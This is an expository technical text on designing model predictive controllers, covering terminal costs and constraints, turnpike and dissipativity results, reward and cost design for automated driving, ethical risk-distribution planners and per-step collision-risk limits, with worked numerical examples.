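Maćkowiak's condition on stocks is a terminal constraint. The simplest terminal constraint in control theory requires each plan to end exactly at the target, which amounts to an infinite terminal cost on every other state. A terminal cost that is too high can do much less damage than having none. In the tripling example, a one-step controller with this constraint has a total cost of 10, compared with the optimum of 9.11, while without any terminal cost its total is infinite.

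A terminal constraint is most restrictive when the horizon is short, because the system has few steps in which to satisfy it. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) compares plans that must end at a point with plans that may end anywhere in a region around it. With a six-step horizon, using the region reduced the closed-loop cost from 48.2 to 15.7. With a 20-step horizon, the two versions performed almost equally well.

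*Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2026) gives the usual requirement for a terminal region. From every state in the region, some permitted action must keep the system inside and lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step (measured from the stage cost at the target, if that is not zero). This ensures that the terminal cost is at least the cost of continuing from the end of the plan. It also ensures that a next plan always exists if the model is right, since the controller can drop the old plan's first step and add one such action at the end.

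For the car approaching a red light, the region could contain all states from which a gentle stop is still possible. The constraint then starts to matter about 106 metres before the line, which is the 42 metres covered by one plan plus the 64 metres needed for a gentle stop. From then on the car always has a plan that stops gently, even though the horizon is still three seconds.

*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* avoids both terminal constraints and terminal costs, because a terminal constraint generally shrinks the set of states from which the controller works, and a terminal cost makes it harder to estimate how far the closed loop falls short of the optimum. The weighted tail that Perez and colleagues add to each plan replaces the constraint with a cost. They show that if an optimal plan ends outside a certain region around the target, it cannot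 have passed through that region earlier. Such a plan therefore incurs at least some minimum cost at each of its $N$ steps, plus a weighted cost for ending outside. From any state where a plan with a total cost below this bound exists, the optimal plan ends in the region without a terminal constraint.

A good terminal cost is worth using when it is easy to compute. In an exercise by Gammelli and colleagues, the reader controls a linear system with limits on state and control, using first the ordinary state weights as the terminal cost and then the solution of the algebraic Riccati equation. The second controller incurs a lower total cost. The Riccati solution gives the exact value function as long as no limit is active, so it correctly accounts for costs beyond the horizon for much of the trajectory.

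### Costs that agree only in the long run

Designers often add terms to a cost to guide behaviour, a practice known as shaping. One popular recipe is to pick a function $F$ of the state and add $F(\text{next state}) - F(\text{state})$ to the stage cost. Over $T$ steps all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\bigl[F(x_{k+1}) - F(x_k)\bigr] = F(x_T) - F(x_0).$$

No action can change $F(x_0)$. Over an unlimited future, $F(x_T)$ makes no difference to the comparison either, provided that it tends to the same finite limit under every course of action being compared. This holds, for instance, if $F$ is continuous and every course must bring the system to rest at the target. Reinforcement learning researchers call the recipe potential-based shaping and like it because it can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

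In a plan of $N$ steps, $F(x_N)$ remains and acts as a terminal cost. Suppose the ten-step controller has the faulty machine, and let $F$ be 3 for a faulty machine and 0 for a sound one. Leaving the fault adds $3 - 3 = 0$ to the stage cost, and repairing it adds $0 - 3 = -3$. The repair now costs 9 in the plan and leaving the fault costs 10, so the controller repairs at once. Two engineers can therefore write stage costs with the same long-run optimum, give both controllers ten-step horizons, and get total costs of 12 and 1,000. Explaining the difference requires looking at the horizon as well as the stage costs.

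*Stabilization of Strictly Pre-Dissipative Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control by Terminal Costs* (Zanon and Grüne, 2025) proves the matching identity for linear systems with quadratic costs. Shaping the stage cost with $F$ and subtracting $F$ from the terminal cost leaves the controller unchanged at every horizon.

The proviso about limits matters too. Zanon and Grüne use the system from Lall's notes, $x_{\text{next}} = 2x + u$ with stage cost $u^2$, in which doing nothing is free and the state runs away. Shaping with $F(x) = x^2$ turns the stage cost into

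$$u^2 + (2x+u)^2 - x^2 = 3x^2 + 4xu + 2u^2,$$

which is positive unless state and action are both zero. Doing nothing now has an infinite cost, and the optimal rule halves the state at every step. The old and new costs rank all the ways of bringing the state to rest identically. They disagree about running away, because $x_T^2$ then has no finite limit.

### Turnpikes and unpaid debts

Many controllers work well with a crude terminal cost or none, because the end of a long plan often has little influence on its beginning. A driver on a long journey joins the motorway, stays on it, and leaves it near the destination, and the last exit hardly affects how the driver joins. Economists call this the turnpike property. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, state it precisely. In an optimal plan of length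 $T$, the distance from the best steady state at time $t$ is at most

$$M\bigl(e^{-\lambda t} + e^{-\lambda (T-t)}\bigr),$$

where $M$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants that do not depend on $T$. The plan has a short approach, a long middle close to the steady state, and a short final arc in which it runs down whatever has no value after the end. A controller that replans never reaches the final arc.

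Breiten and Pfeiffer prove that the controls a receding-horizon controller produces approach the exact solution exponentially fast as the horizon grows. Their terminal cost is only linear, and it multiplies each state variable by a fixed coefficient equal to the slope, in that variable, that the value function approaches at the steady state when a long future remains.

A condition called strict dissipativity underlies many results of this kind. Write $x^\star, u^\star$ for the best steady state and its action. The condition asks for a function $\lambda(x)$ (a function this time, not a rate) such that

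$$\ell(x,u) - \ell(x^\star,u^\star) + \lambda(x) - \lambda(f(x,u)) \;\ge\; \alpha(\|x - x^\star\|),$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and rises from there. One can think of $\lambda$ as the contents of a store, such as the charge in a battery. A machine can run more cheaply than its best steady state for a while by drawing on the store. The condition says that once each step has paid for what it took out, being away from the steady state always costs extra. It also requires $\lambda$ to have a lower bound, so the machine can't draw on the store for ever.

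The doubling system satisfies the inequality with $\lambda(x) = -x^2$, but this storage function has no lower bound. As the state runs away, $\lambda$ keeps falling, and the stage cost never accounts for the decrease. Grüne and Zanon call such problems strictly pre-dissipative. A common remedy is a hard limit on the state, which also bounds $\lambda$ from below. The system then settles only near the target, at a distance that depends on the limit, so a limit set only to prevent runaway also determines where the system settles. In the doubling system, which is linear, doubling the permitted range doubles that distance.

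The 2025 and 2026 papers instead add a terminal cost at the end of each plan. Zanon and Grüne treat linear systems, for which a quadratic terminal cost is enough, without any terminal constraint. The general condition in Grüne and Zanon is that the terminal cost plus $\lambda$ is zero at the steady state and nowhere negative. Under some technical assumptions, a long enough horizon then brings the system exactly to the steady state. For the doubling system, any terminal cost $a x^2$ with $a > 0$ satisfies this condition. With $a = 0.1$, one-step plans multiply the state by 1.82 at each step and two-step plans by 1.47, but three-step plans multiply it by 0.97 and four-step plans by 0.65. With $a = 0$ the factor is 2 at every horizon, so a longer horizon alone does not help.

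If the terminal cost plus $\lambda$ only has a lower bound, the system ends up near the steady state, and a longer horizon brings it closer. Grüne and Zanon show the difference on $x_{\text{next}} = 2x + x^3 + 1 + u$, again with stage cost $u^2$. The best steady state is about −0.68. Without a terminal cost, the state diverges. With a terminal cost of $2x^2$, whose minimum is at zero, it settles close to −0.68 but not on it. With the smaller terminal cost $x^2 + 1.36x$, whose minimum is at −0.68, three-step plans bring it to the steady state up to rounding error.

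### A procedure

The horizon a controller needs also depends on what its stage cost penalizes. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2022) studies costs that penalize chosen outputs plus a small multiple of effort. If the rest of the system settles by itself while the controller forces those outputs to zero, reducing the weight on effort shortens the necessary horizon, in theory as far as one likes. A bicycle, by contrast, has to steer briefly to the left before it can turn right, and a short plan may cover only the wrong turn. For systems of this type, reducing the weight on effort lengthens the necessary horizon without limit, and some have a minimum horizon that no choice of weight can reduce.

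With that in mind, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. List the actions that cost something now and pay off later, such as repairs, early braking or charging a battery. For each one, work out how long the benefit takes to exceed the cost. The horizon has to cover that time, or the terminal cost has to make up the difference.
2. Check the weights inside the plan. They should be equal or fall at a constant rate. A drop right after the first step invites postponement. Extra weight on later steps is less dangerous, and Perez and colleagues cite a scheme that stabilizes a system by raising the penalty steeply enough along the plan.
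3. Choose a terminal cost. For a linear system that tracks a target, use the Riccati solution. For an economic cost, Grüne and Zanon suggest computing the best steady state first. The same calculation yields the slope of $\lambda$ there, and the terminal cost takes the opposite slope plus a quadratic term $c\,\|x - x^\star\|^2$. The designer raises $c$ until simulations of the closed loop settle. Where no formula fits, some teams learn the terminal cost from data.
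4. Add a terminal constraint if the plan could end in a state from which there is no way back, such as driving too fast to stop before an obstacle.
5. Lengthen the horizon until the first action of the plan hardly changes, then see whether the computer can keep up. If it can't, improve the terminal cost or change what the stage cost penalizes.
6. Simulate the closed loop for many times the length of the horizon and add up the written cost that the machine actually pays. Repeat with double the horizon.

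The last step is necessary because a longer horizon is not always better. *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules* proves that performance improves steadily as the horizon lengthens in one quadratic model of production planning, but the Riccati recursion can produce an unstable controller after stable ones. Testing a few neighbouring horizons takes little work, though an unchanged result doesn't prove that the horizon is adequate. In the repair example, horizons of five and ten steps give the same wrong behaviour.

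### Signs of a wrong choice

The most useful warning is a predicted plan cost that stays flat in the controller's log. If the stage cost is zero at the target, the predicted cost should fall as the machine incurs costs on the way there. In the first repair example, it stays at 10 while the machine incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and in the second it stays at 9.4. Steady disturbances can also keep the predicted cost flat, so this test should be run in a simulation without them.

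If an action is always planned for a step or two ahead but never taken, this suggests that the weights inside the plan are wrong, and the designer should correct them before changing the horizon. If the machine settles at a point that shifts when someone changes the horizon or widens a limit, the terminal cost is probably missing or has the wrong slope at the steady state. If the solver often finds no plan, this suggests that the horizon is too short for the terminal constraint, or that there is no terminal constraint and earlier plans led the machine into a state from which no feasible plan exists.

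Odd behaviour at the far end of a plan is usually harmless because the controller discards those steps. For example, a plan may let the battery run flat in its last few steps, which is the final arc of the turnpike. This becomes a fault when the battery starts to run down in the first step, because the machine carries out that step.

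## Writing the stage cost and the constraints

The horizon and the terminal cost determine how far ahead a controller accounts for outcomes, and the stage cost and the constraints determine which outcomes it accounts for. To write the stage cost and the constraints, a designer must decide which outcomes matter and to whom, what units to measure them in, how much weight to give each, which to turn into constraints, and what to relax when no plan can satisfy every constraint.

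Much of the published advice comes from reinforcement learning for automated driving, where a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the advice carries over. But the same numbers can lead to different choices, because a learner usually adds up its reward over a whole trip, while a receding-horizon controller adds up its cost over one short plan.

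### Outcomes, people and units

For a car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. A second list should name the people affected, such as passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, residents and the manufacturer. Comparing the two lists shows the gaps. A cost that omits an outcome gives it no weight, and the cost for the car that braked late for the red light had terms for speed and comfort but none for the driver behind.

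*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) organizes the second list by moral claims. Every road user has a claim on how the car treats them, and the claim is stronger if a collision would hurt them more. The passenger may have an additional claim, because the car acts on their behalf. Evans and colleagues rule out adding claims together, so a hundred slightly delayed commuters can't outweigh one injured cyclist. An ordinary stage cost adds its terms together, so enough small delays can outweigh an injury.

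Knox and colleagues repeat an old rule for writing down outcomes, which is to measure what people want and not how the machine should achieve it. Nobody wants a car to stay in its lane for its own sake. A penalty for changing lanes is shaping, and it can backfire by discouraging a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. By this standard, most tracking costs in predictive control are shaping too. Some shaping is hard to avoid, because the reasons for keeping to the middle of a lane often lie beyond a three-second plan. But the designer can keep the guiding terms separate from the terms that measure outcomes, and use only the latter to score how the car actually drives. (Potential-based shaping is easier to check, since within a plan it amounts to a terminal cost.)

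Even a genuine outcome can be hard to measure. If progress is the share of the route covered, a car that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

The terms need a common unit before they can be added, and Knox and colleagues suggest money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a tenth of a second is worth about 0.06 cents, and the car should accept an extra risk of death of at most 1 in 20 billion to save it. The prices then serve as weights, and a regulator can dispute each one separately. Some outcomes are hard to price, such as breaking traffic law, where the penalties include fines, lost time and sometimes prison. Prices can also overlap,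 so a stage cost that includes both collisions and repairs counts the same damage twice.

### Weights, and eight checks on them

Where no prices exist, designers usually find weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts of how this was done for eight papers. In every case, the designers had written a weighted sum, watched what their program learned, and adjusted the sum until they liked the result. Weights found this way fit the situations the team happened to test and the algorithm it used.

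In a receding-horizon controller, the weights are also tuned to the horizon. An engineer could get the ten-step controller from the repair example to repair its machine by raising the cost of the fault from 1 to 1.3 per step. The machine would then behave well, but the stage cost would overstate how bad the fault is. If someone later lengthened the horizon to 20 steps, the controller would make repairs that cost up to 26, even though a repair saves only 20 in that time.

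Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks that apply to both rewards and costs. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving, without a good argument that they do no harm |
| 2. Order of preference | Two trips that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
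| 3. Risk tolerance | A gamble that scores better than staying parked but that people would refuse |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights tuned to help the program learn, not to measure the task better |
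| 8. Incomplete description | Unreported reward terms, discounting, step length or conditions for ending a trip |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on learned driving, mostly from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen of the papers clearly used shaping. For nine, they could calculate how the reward ranked a car that crashes halfway to its destination against one that stays parked. The crash ranked higher in seven of them. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

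A small example shows how such a ranking comes about. Suppose a car earns 100 points over a 10 km trip, in proportion to distance, and loses 40 for a collision. Staying parked scores 0, while crashing halfway scores 50 − 40 = 10. With a penalty of 150, the same crash scores −100, which is worse than staying parked. But a car that crashes halfway on every second trip still averages 0, so driving with a crash every 15 km scores as well as staying parked. For driving to outscore parking only when crashes are more than 100,000 km apart, the penalty has to be a million points.

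A receding-horizon controller with the same scoring weighs a crash only against the distance covered in one plan. At 50 km/h, a three-second plan covers 42 metres, worth 0.42 points. Even the 40-point penalty is about a hundred times as large, so the controller never chooses a certain crash over stopping. It will, however, accept a 1% chance of a crash to avoid losing those 42 metres. With a penalty of a million points, it will accept a chance of about 4 in 10 million. A designer should therefore run the second and third checks over the length of a plan as well as over a whole trip.

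Low collision penalties had a practical purpose in reinforcement learning. An agent that loses a million points per crash early in training may learn never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. A predictive controller with a written cost function doesn't learn by crashing, so its designer can set the full penalty from the start.

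Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, still found many of the same habits. Most of the papers they reviewed simply added up the terms, and others weighted them by hand. The simplest safety terms gave the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The eight checks were the only procedure they found for validating a reward, and they considered looking for loopholes by hand impractical in a task as complex as driving.

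Some recent predictive controllers no longer use a fixed collision penalty. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, penalize each plan for the expected severity of a collision, which depends on its probability and consequences. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead treats safety as a constraint that must hold with a chosen probability.

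### Costs as consequences, constraints as rules

In 2016, the Stanford engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton used moral philosophy to decide which outcomes belong in the cost and which in the constraints. They proposed that a cost function corresponds to consequentialism and a constraint to deontological ethics. Consequentialism judges an act by its results and lets a good result make up for a bad one, while deontological ethics judges it by rules that ordinary benefits can't override.

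Gerdes and Thornton argued that a car needs both costs and constraints. A car that only minimized expected injury might choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet over one without, because the first is more likely to survive, and this would punish people for wearing helmets. It would also need to know far more about people and crashes than its sensors can detect. Gerdes and Thornton therefore wanted a constraint against collisions, which are easier to recognize than injuries. They preferred to treat traffic laws as costs, because human drivers weigh those laws against other aims, for instance when they cross a double yellow line to get around a parked van.

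In their simulation, a car drives along a two-lane road with a shoulder, and an obstacle blocks its lane. The cost penalizes distance from the lane centre and abrupt steering. With hard lane boundaries, the only permitted plan is to brake, so the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, obstructing other traffic. With soft boundaries, the car can go round the obstacle. Where the road allows overtaking, a low penalty for entering the other lane lets the car pass on that side, while the constraint against collisions keeps it out of oncoming traffic. Elsewhere, the designer can keep that penalty high and let the car use the shoulder.

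Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about his work with Ford, he argued that an automated car should break the traffic code only when necessary to avoid a collision, and should never endanger a third person to save someone else. This makes traffic law a rule with one exception instead of a cost to weigh against speed. Unless the traffic code lets drivers pass an obstruction, a strict reading of this rule would keep the car behind the obstacle, because stopping is enough to avoid a collision.

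The analogy is useful because it prompts designers to ask of every outcome whether anything could make up for it. It is less exact as a description of the mathematics, because a hard constraint is equivalent to a cost that is zero for permitted plans and infinite for all others. The usual collision constraint is also about results, since it requires that the predicted positions of the car and the cyclist never overlap. A driver who is standing still when a cyclist rides into the car hasn't broken any rule against hitting people, but the predicted overlap would still violate the constraint.

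Costs don't match consequentialism exactly either. A consequentialist counts all foreseeable results, while the cost of a plan without a terminal cost includes only those within the horizon. Choosing the best act at every step also doesn't guarantee a good overall result. In the tripling example, the two-step controller computed an optimal plan at every step and still drove the state to infinity.

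A constraint also differs from a rule that a person applies to their own actions, because it applies to a plan that the controller will mostly discard. Even if every plan so far has satisfied the constraint, the car may still reach a state from which no plan can satisfy it.

### What gives way

When no plan satisfies all the constraints, the car still has to act. Gerdes and Thornton proposed three ranked rules. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to obey the first rule, and it should not hit any other object unless that is the only way to obey the first two. They suggested programming the rules as soft constraints, with larger penalties for breaking higher-ranked rules.

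Soft constraints bring back the trade-offs that rules were supposed to prevent. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 1,000 for hitting another vehicle and 1 for hitting any other object. When collisions are certain, the ranking holds, because no car will hit a thousand vehicles at once. But if the planner weights penalties by probability, a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as much as certainly hitting a vehicle. The ratio between two penalties sets how much risk of one collision the planner will accept to avoid the other, so someone should choose it deliberately.

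A soft constraint can also act as a rule in one situation and as a cost in another. Let $x$ be how many metres the car is over a lane line, and suppose the rest of the cost is $(x-1)^2$, so that without the line the car would go one metre over. A soft constraint adds a charge of $\rho$ per metre, and the planner minimizes

$$(x-1)^2 + \rho x, \qquad x \ge 0 .$$

With $\rho = 4$, the best choice is $x = 0$, as with a hard constraint. Now suppose an obstacle changes the rest of the cost to $(x-3)^2$. With the same charge, the best choice is $x = 1$, so the car crosses the line. At the line, moving over reduces the rest of the cost by 2 per metre in the first case and 6 in the second, and the charge stops the car only if it is at least that high. A squared charge, $\rho x^2$, never stops it completely. In the first case, the car would settle at $x = 1/(1+\rho)$, which is slightly over the line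 however large $\rho$ is.

The horizon also affects whether the car crosses the line. Suppose the stage cost is 1 for each step spent standing behind the obstacle and 40 for crossing the line. A car that plans thirty steps ahead waits for ever, because waiting adds up to only 30 over the whole plan, just as the controller with the faulty machine never made the repair. The soft boundary then acts as a hard one, and the programmer may not notice until a car gets stuck.

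A designer can avoid exchange rates by optimizing in stages. The planner first minimizes the violation of the top rule. Among the plans that achieve that minimum, it then minimizes the violation of the second rule, and so on. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a learned driver with such a strict order. They also recommend rulebooks, which can leave some rules unranked against each other. But almost any movement carries some risk to pedestrians, so a car that minimized this risk before considering anything else might never move. The learned driver therefore had a threshold for each objective, which someone had to tune by hand.

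### Sorting plans and distributing risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine ranking and weighing. Their planner, developed in Munich, replans every tenth of a second:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each poses to every road user, including the car's occupants.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a predicted collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
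3. It takes the best level that contains any trajectories and calculates their costs.
4. It carries out the first step of the trajectory with the lowest cost.

For valid trajectories, the cost adds up risk, comfort and progress. If none is valid, only risk counts until a valid one appears.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm $H$ lies between 0 and 1 and represents the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user $A$, colliding with $B$ at an angle $\alpha$, this change is

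$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\sqrt{v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}},$$

where $m$ is mass and $v$ is speed. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants $c$ to US accident data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the formula gives a change of 47.6 km/h for the pedestrian and 2.4 km/h for the car. A planner that considered only its own occupants would therefore have little reason to avoid pedestrians.

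The probabilities of a collision at successive moments of a plan are not independent, so the planner doesn't add them up. For each person $i$, it takes the highest value of probability times harm along the trajectory as the risk $R_i$. With $n$ people, it then combines

$$J_B = \frac1n\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|, \qquad J_M = \bigl(\max_i H_i\bigr)^{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the average risk, the second measures inequality, and the third is the worst possible harm to anyone, however unlikely. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, the exponent $\gamma \ge 1$ shrinks the third term, which would otherwise dwarf the others. A fourth term, $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$, reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule, with $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The total is

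$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R .$$

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives an example in which the terms rank two options differently. Under option A, one person faces a 50% chance of a collision with harm 1, and a second person faces no risk. Under option B, both face a 50% chance of a collision with harm 0.6. The first term favours A because the average risk is 0.25 under A and 0.30 under B, but the second and third terms favour B.

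Geisslinger and colleagues gave the fourth term, $J_R$, the same weight as the first, $J_B$, so that the planner would never gain by endangering a responsible person. But in the formula as printed, $J_B$ is an average and $J_R$ is a plain sum, so together they give person $i$'s risk a weight of $w_B(1/n - r_i)$. With five people and $r_i = 0.5$, this is $-0.3\,w_B$, and these two terms would favor plans that increase that person's risk. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well removes the problem. The tests left $J_R$ out because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

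Geisslinger took the other weights from an online survey in which 247 people chose between ways of distributing risk. The weights averaged 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for the worst harm and 0.12 for equality, but participants disagreed widely. With these average weights, the planner would choose option B. The participants were mostly young men from Germany, so the survey demonstrates a method for deriving weights from people's choices but doesn't establish what the public wants.

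Geisslinger then ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, many of them designed to be dangerous. The table shows the total estimated harm from all collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists are also included in the figures for other road users.

| What the planner minimizes | Car's occupants | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
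| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixture from the survey | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Taking any account of average or personal risk nearly halves the total harm. Replacing a selfish planner with the survey's mixture hardly changes the total, but it more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. This reduction is less certain because it depends on few collisions, and in the 2022 tests with equal weights, harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The most surprising result is in the row for the worst possible harm, where a planner that tries to protect the worst-off person in every plan did almost as badly over the 2,000 scenes as one that ignored risk. This planner ignores probability, so it may avoid a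 severe but very unlikely collision by accepting a likely one that is slightly less severe.

The maximum acceptable risk works as a soft constraint. In one scene, a car follows a slow scooter while lorries approach in the other lane. Without a risk limit, the planner overtakes because its cost function penalizes driving slowly. With a limit of $10^{-7}$, it stays behind the scooter. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes weighing the risk of automated cars against their benefits, as regulators do with medicines.

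A stricter limit did not always make the driving safer. For the planner with the survey's weights, a limit of $10^{-5}$ reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but with a limit of $10^{-6}$ total harm was 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this partly to simulated drivers who never brake for a slow or stationary car. In a version with no risk terms in its cost, tightening the limit from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ increased the average risk by about a fifth. When no trajectory met the limit, that version chose among all of them using a cost that did not include risk. What the planner does when it can't meet a limit may therefore matter as much as the limit.

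Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A cyclist who can't see the car, for example, is less certain than the car about what the car will do next. Their controller calculates the risk of each encounter twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other's presumed uncertainty about the car. In 683 simulated scenes, minimizing the average of the two instead of the car's risk increased the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the others' by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimizing only the others' risk gave the highest total risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the others' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated road users again didn't react to the car.

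The Munich planner had also run only in simulation when it appeared in a journal in 2023. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### What a risk limit per step allows

A limit of one in ten million can be strict or lax, depending on what it applies to. Suppose it applies to the chance that a collision begins during any one executed step. At ten steps a second, ten million steps take about 278 hours. A car whose risk was always at the limit would average one collision in that time. At 50 km/h, that is one every 13,900 km, roughly a year's driving for many private cars. If 10,000 such cars each drove for an hour a day, they would average about 36 collisions a day in total.

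| Limit per step | Steps per second | Hours per collision | Kilometres per collision at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 278 | 13,900 |
| 1 in 10 million | 20 | 139 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 27,800 | 1.39 million |

The second row shows why the limit should come from a target per hour or per kilometre. If someone installs a computer that runs twice as many steps a second and leaves the limit per step unchanged, the permitted collision rate doubles. For a target of one collision in $D$ kilometres, at $v$ km/h and $f$ steps a second, the limit per step is $v/(3600 f D)$.

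The Munich limit of $10^{-7}$ applies to probability times harm at the most dangerous moment of a whole plan, so it doesn't convert in this way. If a collision would have a harm of 0.1, the limit allows a collision probability of one in a million at that moment. The planner may also exceed the limit when no trajectory meets it.

Adding up the risks of successive plans overstates the danger. Suppose a car's three-second plan has thirty steps, each with a collision risk of one in ten million. The whole plan has a risk of about three in a million. The car replans at every step, so it makes 36,000 plans in an hour, and their risks add up to 0.108, or about one collision every nine hours. The correct figure for the hour is 0.0036. The sum is thirty times too high because each moment appears in thirty overlapping plans. The later steps of a plan are also poor evidence of what will happen, because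 the car will have replanned by then.

For the same reason, an auditor should add up only the risks of the steps the car carries out. Each risk should be the chance that a collision begins in that step, given what the car knows at the time. These chances add up to the expected number of collisions, even if dangerous moments tend to cluster. The limit still has to cover the whole plan. A limit on the first step alone would take effect too late, because the car can hardly do anything to prevent a crash a tenth of a second before it happens.

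Limits on other violations, such as being outside the lane, raise a related difficulty. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) compares a limit at each step with a limit for the whole mission. The chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. A designer who wants a 99.9% chance of an hour without violations can therefore get it by limiting the chance to 1 in 36 million at each step of a tenth of a second. This limit is often much stricter than necessary, because a car that is over the line at one step will probably still be over it at the next, and the sum counts both steps.

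Wang and Gros therefore limit the risk of the whole mission, which complicates replanning. Suppose a car starts with a 99.9% chance of finishing safely, and bad luck on the way reduces the chance to 99%. If every new plan had to offer 99.9%, there might be no acceptable plan. Wang and Gros instead require the new plan to be at least as safe as continuing with the old one from the present state, or nearly so. The old plan always meets this condition, so there is always an acceptable plan. They prove that if no new plan is less safe than continuing with the old one, the mission keeps its original 99.9% guarantee. If each new plan may be slightly less safe, the reductions compound. At 36,000 plans an hour, allowing each to retain only 99.999% of the previous safety would reduce the guarantee for the hour to about 70%.

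This guarantee requires every plan to extend to the end of the mission, so the horizon shortens as the mission proceeds. A receding horizon needs another way to ensure that a next plan exists. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* uses a terminal region for this. The proof assumes that some action at the end of the old plan always keeps the system inside the region. How demanding this assumption is depends on how tightly the designer can bound the random errors in the predictions.

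## Choosing the prediction model and the learned parts

The solver applies costs and constraints only to predicted states, so two controllers with the same written cost can behave differently if their prediction models differ. A difference in prediction models can also offset a difference in written costs, so that two controllers behave identically.

In the tripling system described earlier, the next state is $3x+u$ and the intended cost is $x^2+u^2$ per step. If its engineers mistakenly model the next state as $2x+u$, a controller with the intended cost and an unlimited horizon chooses $u=-1.62x$. The model predicts that each step will shrink the state to 0.38 times its size. Each step actually multiplies the state by 1.38, so it grows without bound even though the controller's cost is exactly right.

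### A wrong model with a cost to match

The obvious remedy is to correct the model. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one can also keep the wrong model and change the cost. Let $\ell$ be the intended stage cost and $V^\star$ the value function of the real system. Let $x^+$ be the real next state, which may be partly random, and $\hat x^+$ the next state according to the model. A discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of each later step. The total expected cost of taking action $u$ now and acting optimally ever after is

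$$Q^\star(x,u) = \ell(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\star(x^+)] .$$

The theorem concerns a planner that uses the wrong model, the terminal cost $V^\star$, and the stage cost

$$\hat\ell(x,u) = Q^\star(x,u) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\star(\hat x^+)] .$$

At every horizon, the first action of its plan is optimal for the real system and the intended cost. Substituting the definition of $Q^\star$ shows why this is plausible:

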